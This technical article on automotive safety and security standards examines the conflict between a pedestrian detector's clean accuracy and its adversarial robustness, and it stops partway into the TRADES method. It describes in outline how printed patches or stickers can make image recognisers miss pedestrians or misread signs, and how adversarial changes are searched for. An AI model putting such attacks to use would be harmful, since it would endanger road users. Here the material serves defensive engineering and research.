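# Conflicts between accuracy and adversarial robustness in safety-security co-engineering

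## What safety, security and robustness each demand of a vehicle

Safety engineering and security engineering both try to keep a vehicle from doing harm. Safety engineers deal with problems nobody intended, such as a worn-out part, a programming mistake or a sensor that cannot cope with low sun. Security engineers deal with people who interfere on purpose, whether to steal the car, read its data or make it behave dangerously. Safety-security co-engineering means developing for both in one process, or in separate processes with planned exchanges. One of its tasks is to find safety and security requirements that conflict with each other.

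Cars now contain parts trained on data, such as neural networks that recognise pedestrians in camera images. Training such a network to withstand deliberate manipulation can make it worse at recognising people in ordinary conditions.

### Three causes of harm

Malfunction is the most familiar cause of danger in a vehicle. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, urged owners of certain Volvo plug-in hybrid and battery electric cars (model years 2020 to 2026) to install a software update immediately because cars without it could lose all braking while going downhill. One serious incident had already happened. Engineers call protection against such failures functional safety, and the standard ISO 26262 covers it.

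A car can also hit someone when every part works as specified. In tests reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a track with weak lighting or none. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, much like a road worker's outfit, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its trials. IIHS could not explain the failures and tested only three cars, but nothing in its account suggests a broken part. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* summarises similar results from tests by the motoring organisation AAA. Avoidance at night had risen from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, but the effect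 of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

In ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) calls protection against such shortcomings the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and singles out machine learning as a field where the problem matters.

A vehicle must also withstand people who want it to err. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, describe an experiment in which researchers put small stickers on road signs. A human driver would ignore the stickers, but they changed how image-recognition software read the sign. A car that finds stop signs by camera will not brake for one that its software reads as something else. The attacks on driving systems that Wooderson and colleagues describe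 all come from research, so they are evidence of what is possible but not of how often anyone tries it. Attacks on vehicles fall under a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

### A pedestrian detector that learns from examples

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a reviewer can check them a few lines at a time. A learned component has no such rules to read. Its developers collect examples, such as images in which someone has marked every pedestrian, and an algorithm adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that such a component imitates the relation between inputs and outputs without anyone specifying that relation. Engineers therefore can't tell how it will behave by inspecting it, and the established methods of analysis do not carry over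 directly. Engineers can still measure its behaviour, so requirements on a learned component mostly take the form of rates that specify how often it may be wrong, and on what inputs.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) fully documents one such component, the pedestrian detector of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, the software passes the current camera image to a neural network, which determines whether it contains a pedestrian. Two further checks reject images unlike the training data and physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both, the car brakes with full force. The setting is deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and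 no more than one pedestrian.

The detector can miss a person, so the car does not brake, or report a person who is not there, so the car brakes for nothing. Borg and colleagues judged a miss very severe but easy to control, since the driver can still brake. They rated braking for nothing as a little less severe, though possibly fatal, and very hard to control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

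Drivers have experienced unwanted braking outside simulators. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* reports a recall over front-camera software that could trigger the brakes too early. By late April 2026, Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four rear-end crashes and four injuries (Consumer Reports, 2026). This was a malfunction caused by a bug, but an attacker can try to cause the same braking with an object that the network classifies as a pedestrian. An attacker can also try to make the network miss a real pedestrian by using a pattern that hides them.

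### Accuracy with and without an attacker

*Clean accuracy* is the share of correct outputs on inputs that nobody has manipulated. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the output stays correct under the worst manipulation within a stated *attack set*. The attack set consists of the manipulations that a requirement covers, for example pixel changes up to a given size or printed patches up to a given area. Let $f(x)$ be the detector's output for image $x$, let $y$ be the right answer, and let $A(x)$ contain every version of the image that the attack set allows, including the untouched one. Then:

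- clean accuracy is the share of images for which $f(x) = y$;
- robust accuracy is the share of images for which $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $A(x)$.

If a detector finds the pedestrian in 950 of 1,000 test images that each show one, its clean accuracy on those images is 95%. If it still finds the pedestrian in 600 of them whatever change an attacker makes from a permitted set (the attack set), its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged, and a larger attack set can lower it but never raise it. A robust accuracy figure is therefore meaningless unless the attack set is stated. Testers also usually estimate robust accuracy by trying attacks, so the true value may be lower than the measured one if an untried attack would succeed.

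*Adversarial training* is a common way to raise robust accuracy, but it can reduce clean accuracy. Developers search for manipulations that make the network fail, train it on the manipulated images with their correct labels, and repeat the search as the network changes.

The word "robustness" can be confusing because it is also used for requirements that do not involve an attacker. Borg and colleagues, for example, list robustness requirements for SMIRK that concern pedestrians of different size, pose and appearance. They gave security a low priority because SOTIF does not cover attacks.

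For the missed pedestrian, the two kinds of accuracy lead to two requirements:

1. In images that nobody has manipulated, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
2. Under the worst manipulation in the attack set, for example any printed patch up to a given area on the pedestrian's clothing, the detector misses at most $\beta$% of pedestrians within 50 m.

The 7% is SMIRK's own limit. The second requirement is a made-up example modelled on the first, because SMIRK has no limit for attacks. $\beta$ has no set value here because choosing it is part of the engineers' problem. SMIRK's limit on false alarms, one per thousand images within 80 m, also applies. Without it, a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would pass both requirements, since it would never miss one.

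Seven per cent sounds careless for a device that is there to save lives, but it refers to single images, and the camera delivers ten a second. A separate SMIRK requirement demands that in 99% of runs of five consecutive images the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one. Scattered misses then do little harm. An attacker's patch is worse, because it stays on the clothing from one image to the next and the misses can come in an unbroken row. (The reflective strips in the IIHS test may have had the same effect without any attacker.)

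The two requirements are compatible as written, since a detector that never missed anyone would meet both. They conflict in training, when developers find that improving the network they can build on one requirement makes it worse on the other.

### The door that must open and stay shut

Safety and security requirements conflicted in cars before neural networks were used in them, and door locks are a simple example. The doors must unlock after a crash so that occupants can get out and rescuers can get in, but they must stay locked when the car is parked to keep thieves out. Kia's *Door lock/unlock features*, a page of an owner's manual, describes one solution, in which all doors unlock when an impact deploys the airbags. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) describes the same conflict in a building, where an emergency door lets people escape a fire but may also let intruders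 in.

*Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) treats crash unlocking as a case where designers cannot fully achieve both safety and security, and usually choose safety even though this disables the car's security system. An attacker who can fake a crash can then exploit the unlocking.

Some manufacturers have instead favored security by fitting deadlocks, which disable the interior handles and buttons so that a thief who breaks a window cannot reach in and open the door. The Autopian explains that anyone still inside is stuck until someone frees them or they break the glass. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists a proposal to require countermeasures.

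Electric locks can also fail in an emergency. Kia warns that the doors may not unlock if the battery or the unlocking system malfunctions. CNA's *China to ban hidden car door handles from 2027 in industry shift* (2026) describes how rescuers in Chengdu failed to open the doors of a burning Xiaomi electric car in October 2025. A Chinese standard due to take effect on 1 January 2027 requires a mechanical exterior handle on every door except the tailgate. After an accident, a door on the side away from the impact must open from outside without tools, according to China Daily's *Concealed door handle ban to boost safety* (2026).

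The door conflict is manageable because engineers can name the condition that separates the two demands, which is whether the airbags have deployed. A short rule covers both cases, and engineers can review it and test each branch. The faked crash signal and the dead battery remain problems, but each is confined to a specific part. The detector has no such condition to build a rule on, because it processes ordinary and manipulated images with the same trained weights and the software has no reliable way to distinguish them.

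### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

The door and the detector also differ in what an attack puts at risk. A thief who gets through an unlocked door mostly takes property, while a door that stays shut after a crash can kill, so it is fairly easy to say that security should yield. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) deals with systems in which safety and security are harder to separate. It takes up the phrase "if it's not secure, it's not safe", which was then becoming common among practitioners.

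Bloomfield and colleagues describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. Traditional safety analysis assumes that things go wrong by chance, not malice. An attacker leaves the hazards the same, but the estimate of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident may no longer hold, so a safety argument that ignores attackers can be wrong about safety itself. Bloomfield and colleagues studied large infrastructure and devices such as infusion pumps rather than cars, and they did not claim that every security issue is a safety issue. Their scheme allows for issues that concern only safety or only security, and ordinary car theft would be an example of the latter.

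When the detector misses a pedestrian, the hazard is that the car does not brake. This hazard is the same whether poor light or a printed patch caused the miss, so both requirements guard against the same collision.

As an invented example, suppose an ordinarily trained detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clean images and 80% under attack, while an adversarially trained one misses 7% and 30%. If a share $p$ of all encounters involves an attack, the overall miss rates in per cent are $5(1-p) + 80p$ and $7(1-p) + 30p$. Adversarial training then reduces the overall miss rate only if $p$ exceeds about 3.8%, and increases it below that. Nobody has a good estimate of $p$, and any measured value would change because attackers choose when to act and which weaknesses to exploit. The rule "safety before security" works tolerably for the door, but it doesn't decide between these detectors because each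 is safer under different conditions.

Engineers have procedures for finding such conflicts, settling them and recording the decision, but they developed them for components like the door lock. Do these procedures work for the detector?

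## How the standards divide safety and security work

An emergency braking system with a learned detector falls under three standards. Under each, engineers describe the system, look for ways it could cause harm, rate the risk and write requirements to reduce it. The standards differ in which causes of harm they cover and how engineers rate the risk. Those differences determine who in a company is responsible for the detector's clean accuracy, who for its robust accuracy, and whether anyone has to choose between the two.

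### ISO 26262 and faults

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers begin with an item definition, which describes the function, its interfaces and the conditions it works in. In the running example, the item is the whole braking function, including the radar, the camera, the detector and the brake command.

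They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They list hazardous events, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian on a country road", and place each event on three scales:

- *severity*, from S0 to S3, is how serious the injuries would be;
- *exposure*, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter;
- *controllability*, from C0 to C3, is how hard it is for the driver or other people to avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest.

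Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If no rating is in a zero class, the lookup table is equivalent to adding the ratings: a total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. For totals below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Borg and colleagues' judgements of SMIRK's two errors could translate into ratings of S3 and C1 for a missed pedestrian and S2 and C3 for unwanted braking, with E4 assumed for both. The miss scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is ASIL B, and the unwanted braking scores 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C. The less severe event gets the higher level because the miss's C1 rating relies on an attentive driver braking in time. ISO requires engineers to validate such assumptions about human behaviour.

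The HARA produces safety goals, the top-level safety requirements, each with its ASIL. Engineers derive more detailed requirements from these goals and assign them to parts of the system, so the detector inherits an ASIL from the goal its requirements come from. The ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements apply and how rigorously the team must work, but it does not specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

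That gap follows from the scope of ISO 26262, which excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system works when nothing is wrong with it. A detector that runs as trained but overlooks a person in low sun has not malfunctioned. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety process behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system. They criticise ISO 26262 for assuming that the specification is safe and covering only departures from it, so the analysis won't cover potholes if the specification omits them.

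Their bigger complaint is that ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they find. For example, a requirement might be to detect a pedestrian within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m. No current perception system does this every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. Developers would treat each violation as a bug to fix in a conventional program, but some errors always remain in a trained network, so it is more useful to ask how many are acceptable.

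### ISO 21448 and a detector that is not good enough

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) addresses that question. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or components that do not perform well enough, and its scope specifically includes emergency intervention systems. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in a traffic scene that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Low sun is one example, and the reflective strips in the IIHS tests appear to be another.

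The team also sets an acceptance criterion, a level of remaining risk that it can justify, and tests whether the car meets it. If the car fails, the team improves the function or restricts its use, then tests again. Werling and colleagues point out that this loop continues after release, as the manufacturer monitors cars on the road. The process produces validation targets, an analysis of triggering conditions, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. SMIRK's limits, such as the 7% limit on missed pedestrians, are requirements of this kind and concern clean accuracy.

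Engineers have to set the number, because ISO 21448 provides a framework for the argument and guidance on measures. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours. A manufacturer can check that rate in road tests because the driver catches the failures. They find the standard vague on how to convert a limit for the whole vehicle into limits for its components. Their objection concerns self-driving cars. Emergency braking is an easier case because a driver is still in charge, but someone still has to show why 7% per image is good enough.

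ISO 21448 explicitly excludes "cybersecurity threats". It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, such as printing a pattern to blind the detector. It does cover misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which would plausibly include a driver paying less attention because the car can brake by itself. A limit on missed detections under attack therefore cannot come from ISO 21448, or from ISO 26262.

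### ISO/SAE 21434 and the attacker

Such a limit has to come from the security side. ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), written jointly with the engineering association SAE International, sets out the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Applied to the detector, the analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. The engineers identify an *asset*, something of value that an attacker could compromise. Here it is the detector's output, and the property at stake is its integrity.
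2. They describe a *damage scenario*, a harmful consequence for a road user. The car hits a pedestrian because it does not brake.
3. They describe a *threat scenario*, the potential cause of that damage. Someone makes the detector overlook the pedestrian.
4. They work out *attack paths*, the deliberate actions involved. Someone designs a pattern, prints it and gets it onto clothing.
5. They rate the impact of the damage and the feasibility of the attack, and combine the two into a risk value.
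6. They decide how to treat the risk.

Impact has four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, which works through an emergency braking system, uses the HARA's severity scale for the safety category. LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, also describes the scale as shared. A collision that the safety team rates S3 therefore has the same severity for the security team. Part 3 of ISO 26262, which contains the HARA, is the only normative reference that ISO lists for the cybersecurity standard.

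*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* rates the feasibility of an attack using an approach that the cybersecurity standard recommends. The approach considers how long the attack takes to develop, what expertise, knowledge of the system and equipment it requires, and what window of opportunity the attacker has. Such a rating can quickly go out of date. For example, the first person to design a printed patch may need months of work and a good understanding of neural networks, but anyone with a printer can copy the pattern once it is online.

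The shared scale covers only severity. ISO defines cybersecurity risk by attack feasibility and impact, without separate factors for exposure or controllability. The security rating therefore has no fixed way to account for the attentive driver who lowered the ASIL of a missed pedestrian. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* adds controllability to its combined method to fix this. Without such a fix, the safety and security teams can agree on how severe a collision would be and still rate its risk very differently.

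The company can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It might avoid the risk by dropping the function that creates it, reduce it through adversarial training or a second sensor, or share it through a contract with a supplier. Retaining the risk means accepting it, and a *cybersecurity claim* can record the justification. If the team chooses to reduce the risk, it writes a cybersecurity goal, for example that a printed object must not suppress the detection of a pedestrian. From that goal it can derive a limit $\beta$ on missed detections under attack. ISO prescribes no specific technology or solution, so the company chooses $\beta$, the attack set and the training method.

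| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | Malfunction | Insufficient specification or performance | Deliberate attack |
| Example in the detector | A memory fault corrupts the network's weights | Low sun hides a pedestrian | A printed patch hides a pedestrian |
| What engineers rate | Severity, exposure, controllability | Remaining risk against an acceptance criterion | Impact, attack feasibility |
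| Main result | Safety goals with ASILs | Validation targets and evidence of acceptable risk | Cybersecurity goals and claims |
| Accuracy concerned | Neither directly | Clean | Robust |

### A duty to talk, but no rule for deciding

The division works well as long as each team can meet its requirements without disturbing the other's. The standards have some provisions for cases where it can't. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues report in *TOMSAC* (2024) that ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 both require companies to identify related disciplines and set up communication channels with them. ISO 26262 mentions cybersecurity explicitly, and ISO/SAE 21434 mentions functional safety.

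ISO 26262 places this duty under its requirements on safety culture, which Ward (2019) finds interesting in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*. Ward, a functional safety specialist at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, also describes an annex with points where the two disciplines might exchange information. It covers management, concept, development and the period after production starts, all from a safety practitioner's perspective. The annex is informative, which under ISO's rules means that it is guidance and must not be interpreted as a requirement. A company could ignore the annex and still comply, provided it had some kind of communication channels.

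In *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues conclude that the standards call for cooperation but give little guidance on how to organise it. They propose eight points at which the teams compare specific documents. At one of these, after the risk analyses, the teams compare the HARA report, the ISO 21448 validation target and the cybersecurity goals. This would be a good point for the detector's teams to notice that the 7% and the $\beta$ apply to the same network. Skoglund and colleagues worked from a final draft of ISO/SAE 21434 and an earlier version of ISO 21448, and they have not tested whether eight points are enough. They also consider an established process for trade-offs essential, but do not specify how the teams should reach a decision.

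Sabaliauskaite and colleagues likewise add their own procedure. When the two teams' comparison reveals a conflict, they look for and evaluate alternative solutions. Neither paper reports a rule in any of the three standards for deciding which requirement takes priority. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey of 68 methods for safety-security co-engineering, 49 of which do not address conflict resolution.

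The missing rule probably doesn't matter much for many conventional components. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues describe the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units, as an early example of a trade-off between safety and security. Security engineers want every message to carry an authentication code, which proves where the message came from. The messages are short and bandwidth is limited, so the codes take up space needed for data that the car uses to operate safely. Engineers generally use lightweight codes. Once the safety and security teams talk, they can count the bits, measure the delay and look for a design that meets both teams' requirements.

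The detector is a harder case. Suppose the security team sets $\beta$ at 20%, and further adversarial training reaches that value only by raising the clean miss rate from 7% to 9%. The safety team objects that its limit is 7%. The teams meet, exchange analyses and record the disagreement, which fulfils their duty to communicate in a way an auditor can confirm. But each of the two networks still fails one requirement, and the standards give no basis for choosing between them.

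The shared severity scale does not help here, because both requirements guard against the same collision and so get the same severity. The networks differ in how likely the collision is and under what conditions. The safety team expresses the risk as an ASIL and the security team as a risk value, and the standards define no conversion between the two. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* provides a single risk matrix whose results map to both scales. Engineers can use it to rank scenarios and treat the worst ones first, but not to decide how many extra misses in ordinary driving to accept for a given reduction in misses under attack.

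Even without a rule for resolving the conflict, the structure of the standards may favour clean accuracy over adversarial robustness. The standards let a security team retain a risk if it records why, but a safety team has no equally simple option for a safety goal. ISO allows a company to depart from a requirement of ISO 26262 if it documents a rationale and has it evaluated, but this provision concerns compliance with the standard and offers no method for weighing a safety goal against a security goal. Teams could therefore prioritise clean accuracy without comparing the two risks.

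Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of European automotive organisations, most of which did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other. The survey predates ISO/SAE 21434, so practice may have improved since.

### The same split in industrial plants

Factories and process plants have a similar arrangement. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which ISO adapted for road vehicles as ISO 26262. The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial automation and control systems. IEC TR 63069 provides a framework for using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements, like the annex in ISO 26262.

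Practitioners disagree about whether a safety standard should go further. In the 2019 exchange to which Ward contributed, Andrew Banks argued that ISO 26262 was right to raise the interaction with security without going deeper. This view is reasonable because the right answer depends on the product, and a rule written for door locks could be wrong for a brake. Martyn Thomas replied that developers and assessors then have to search for an accepted way to comply, and that he knew of no international standard that offered one.

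Thomas also saw a problem with strict rules. If a safety function needs very strong evidence, such as a formal proof, and that evidence must also hold against attackers, most off-the-shelf components would be unusable. A learned detector would be at least as hard to qualify, because tests against known attacks fall far short of proving that no printed pattern can fool it.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and learned components

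None of the three main standards was written primarily for components that learn from data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, fills part of this gap. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, requires less consensus than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems, and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. Unlike ISO 21448, it also applies to AI that does not interpret the car's surroundings, such as software that tunes an engine.

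Wooderson and colleagues explain where it comes into the process. The team first designs the system under ISO 26262 and assigns safety requirements to its parts. If one of the parts uses AI, the team then applies ISO/PAS 8800 to that part. For the detector, engineers would take a requirement such as "detect pedestrians in the car's path" and define the range of images it applies to. They would then limit how often the output may be wrong, choose metrics and thresholds, and plan the data, the tests and the monitoring in use. (An annex also contains a worked example of the hazard analysis STPA.)

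ISO acknowledges that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on what makes a component safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore concentrates on principles for a project-specific safety argument. Werling and colleagues object that it presupposes someone has already derived measurable performance targets for the AI component from the risk limit for the whole vehicle. ISO 21448 was vague about this step.

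A month before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Ullrich and colleagues criticised automotive standards for AI safety for paying less attention than general AI standards to data and to the whole life of a system. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses at least part of this criticism. It has a long clause on datasets, from safety analysis and design to maintenance, and another on measures during operation.

Hazard analysis is outside its scope. ISO leaves that to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or application-specific standards, so the detector's requirements come from analyses done under those standards. A table of related publications in the introduction lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448, the automated driving specification ISO/TS 5083 and two general AI documents. The table omits ISO/SAE 21434, both in the published edition and in ISO's draft of August 2024. A team that relied only on the publications in the table would give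 the detector a requirement on clean accuracy but none on robust accuracy, because it would not draw requirements from the TARA.

The table alone does not show that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out attacks. The August draft listed "robust learning" among the training measures in an informative annex, and engineers use that term for training against manipulation as well as against noise and bad data. But a technique in an informative annex is only a suggestion. The listing neither requires a robustness limit nor specifies what to do if the technique reduces clean accuracy.

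### Which standard covers an adversarial patch

A jacket with a printed pattern can make the detector miss whoever wears it. No part of the car has failed when this happens, so there is no fault for ISO 26262 to cover. The pattern triggers a performance insufficiency in the network, as ISO 21448 defines it, but that standard excludes cybersecurity threats. The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 fit better, because someone acts deliberately, the detector's output loses its integrity and a road user is harmed. The attacker never connects to the car, but ISO defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions and does not mention intrusion. Wooderson and colleagues also treat such manipulated inputs as a security matter and list them as a possible attack on object detection.

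A deliberate patch therefore falls under ISO/SAE 21434. If a fashion designer who never thought about cars happens to put the same pattern on a jacket, the jacket is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, even though the camera image and the collision are identical. Classification is harder when someone designs a pattern to defeat surveillance cameras and sells it on T-shirts, which a buyer might wear because they look good. The pattern was meant to fool cameras, but nobody has attacked a vehicle.

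A patch can therefore fall between the standards. Skoglund and colleagues assign performance limitations to ISO 21448, and malicious misuse and vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. A patch is malicious misuse of a performance limitation. Security engineers may reason that nobody has broken into the software and that the remedy is better training, which is the perception team's job. The perception team may point to the exclusion in ISO 21448. Both positions are understandable, but as a result nobody sets $\beta$. Werling and colleagues warn of "responsibility gaps" where safety standards meet each other, and the same risk exists where they meet security standards.

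The opposite error is to count the patch twice. The same collision will appear in the HARA as a hazardous event and in the TARA as a damage scenario. This overlap is useful because it shows the teams they are working on the same accident. Problems start when both teams write their own requirements for the network. The safety team might test unusual clothing and the security team printed patches, each with its own limits and test images, and the developers would have to train one network towards two overlapping targets.

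Safety and security teams can also rely on the same protection without noticing. SMIRK rejects images that look unlike its training data. A safety team could count on this check to catch strange inputs while a security team counts on it to catch adversarial patches. The check can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no detection to correct. It might stop a false alarm, unless an attacker designs a pattern that fools both the detector and the check.

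A company can avoid most of this by sorting patterns by their effect on the image, regardless of who made them or why. One team would keep a single list of difficult images, drawn from both the analysis of triggering conditions and the TARA. The TARA would still have to define the attack set, because attackers search for the worst pattern, and a sample of ordinary clothing gives little information about that pattern. The standards permit this arrangement but do not require it.

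### Revisions and new documents

All of these standards may change in the next few years. ISO marked Part 9 of ISO 26262, on safety analyses, "to be revised" in July 2024, and by June 2026 it had given ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 the same status. In August 2026 the British Standards Institution listed ISO's cybersecurity standard as current but under review. These labels don't show what will change, so it is unclear whether any of the next editions will include a way to settle conflicts.

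ISO/TS 5083, which applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024. Other documents cover AI in any industry. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover the use of AI in safety-related systems, and ISO/IEC 27090 will give guidance on security threats to AI systems. In August 2025, Wooderson and colleagues described TS 22440 as in preparation and 27090 as at an early stage. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI. In these general documents too, one committee covers the safety of a learned component and another covers its security.

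## Why making a model robust can cost accuracy

The safety team's 7% limit and the security team's $\beta$ conflict only in training, and what engineers can do about the conflict depends on its cause. If every possible detector had to give up some accuracy to resist manipulation, the teams could only choose how much to give up. If the loss comes from today's training methods, better methods or more data might remove it. Researchers have argued for both views since about 2018, with proofs on both sides.

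### Two objectives for one set of weights

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Let $\theta$ stand for all of them together, and let the *loss* $L(x, y; \theta)$ measure how far the network's output for image $x$ is from the right answer $y$. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(x, y; \theta)\,\big]$$

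Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the loss under the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, y; \theta)\,\Big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the attack set, expressed as changes to the image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) present the two objectives in this form in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Like most researchers, they use sets of small changes. A common set lets an attacker change every pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 (written 8/255), a change that is hard to see. They add that the right $\Delta$ depends on the application. For the pedestrian detector, it would contain printed patches.

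Developers usually solve the inner problem, the search for the worst change, step by step. They compute whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, adjust the value slightly in that direction, reduce the total change to the permitted size if it exceeds it, and repeat.

Training for accuracy and training for robustness adjust the same parameters $\theta$, so a change that helps the network detect a pedestrian wearing an adversarial patch also changes its output for pedestrians without one.

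Using the same weights for clean and attacked images doesn't necessarily make the two objectives conflict. The attacker may leave the image unchanged, so a network with zero adversarial loss would also have zero ordinary loss. The objectives conflict when training can't bring the adversarial loss to zero, because the weights with the lowest average loss on clean images are then generally not the ones with the lowest loss under attack.

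Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training examples. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The altered images probably served as extra training data. The benefit shrank as the researchers added examples, and with the full datasets, adversarial training gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. The loss was larger when they trained against stronger attackers, and it still occurred when they mixed unaltered images into the training batches.

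### A task that rules out having both

To explain the fall, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example has two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise;
- $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

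Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label about 51% of the time. But their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time if $p = 0.95$.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. This hardly affects the strong feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$. But it can move the average of the weak features from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the classifier that relied on that average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

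A cleverer combination of the features doesn't solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against this attacker. (The $\delta$ in this formula is a rate of errors, not a change to an image.) For $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the bound is $19 \times 0.01$, or 19%.

Counting cases shows where the 19% comes from. In 1,000 clean examples, the strong feature is wrong in about 50. A classifier that may make only 10 errors has to follow the weak features in at least 40 of those 50, or 80%. Now the attacker flips the weak features in 1,000 examples. In 950 of them, the strong feature is right and the weak features are wrong. The classifier can't distinguish these from the 50 earlier cases, because the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in both. It therefore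 follows the weak features in at least 80% of the 950 as well, and gets at most 190 right. In the remaining 50 attacked examples, all the features point to the wrong label, so these examples can't raise the total above 190.

The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and 95% when clean accuracy is 95%. A classifier that ignores the weak features reaches 95% on both measures. In this task, robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points, and no amount of additional data reduces that loss.

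The two training objectives lead to these classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues show that, under slightly stricter conditions, a standard type of linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss has a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. When it is trained on the adversarial loss, its clean and robust accuracies are both $p$.

The strong feature could be loosely compared to the outline of a human body, and the weak features to thousands of faint regularities in texture and colour that tend to occur with pedestrians. It is unclear how closely real images resemble the model. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in handwritten digits, where an ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to weakly informative pixels and a robust one ignored them, but this is an easy task and the results match the model only qualitatively. The proof also depends on the strong feature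 sometimes being wrong. If the outline always showed correctly whether a pedestrian was present, $p$ would be 1 and a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

### TRADES and the price of a robust point

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give developers a way to choose between the two kinds of accuracy. They split the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy, into two parts:

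$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right, but with so little margin that a permitted change to the image can lead to a wrong answer. A detector with 95% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has a robust error of 40%, made up of 5% natural error and 35% boundary error.

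Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

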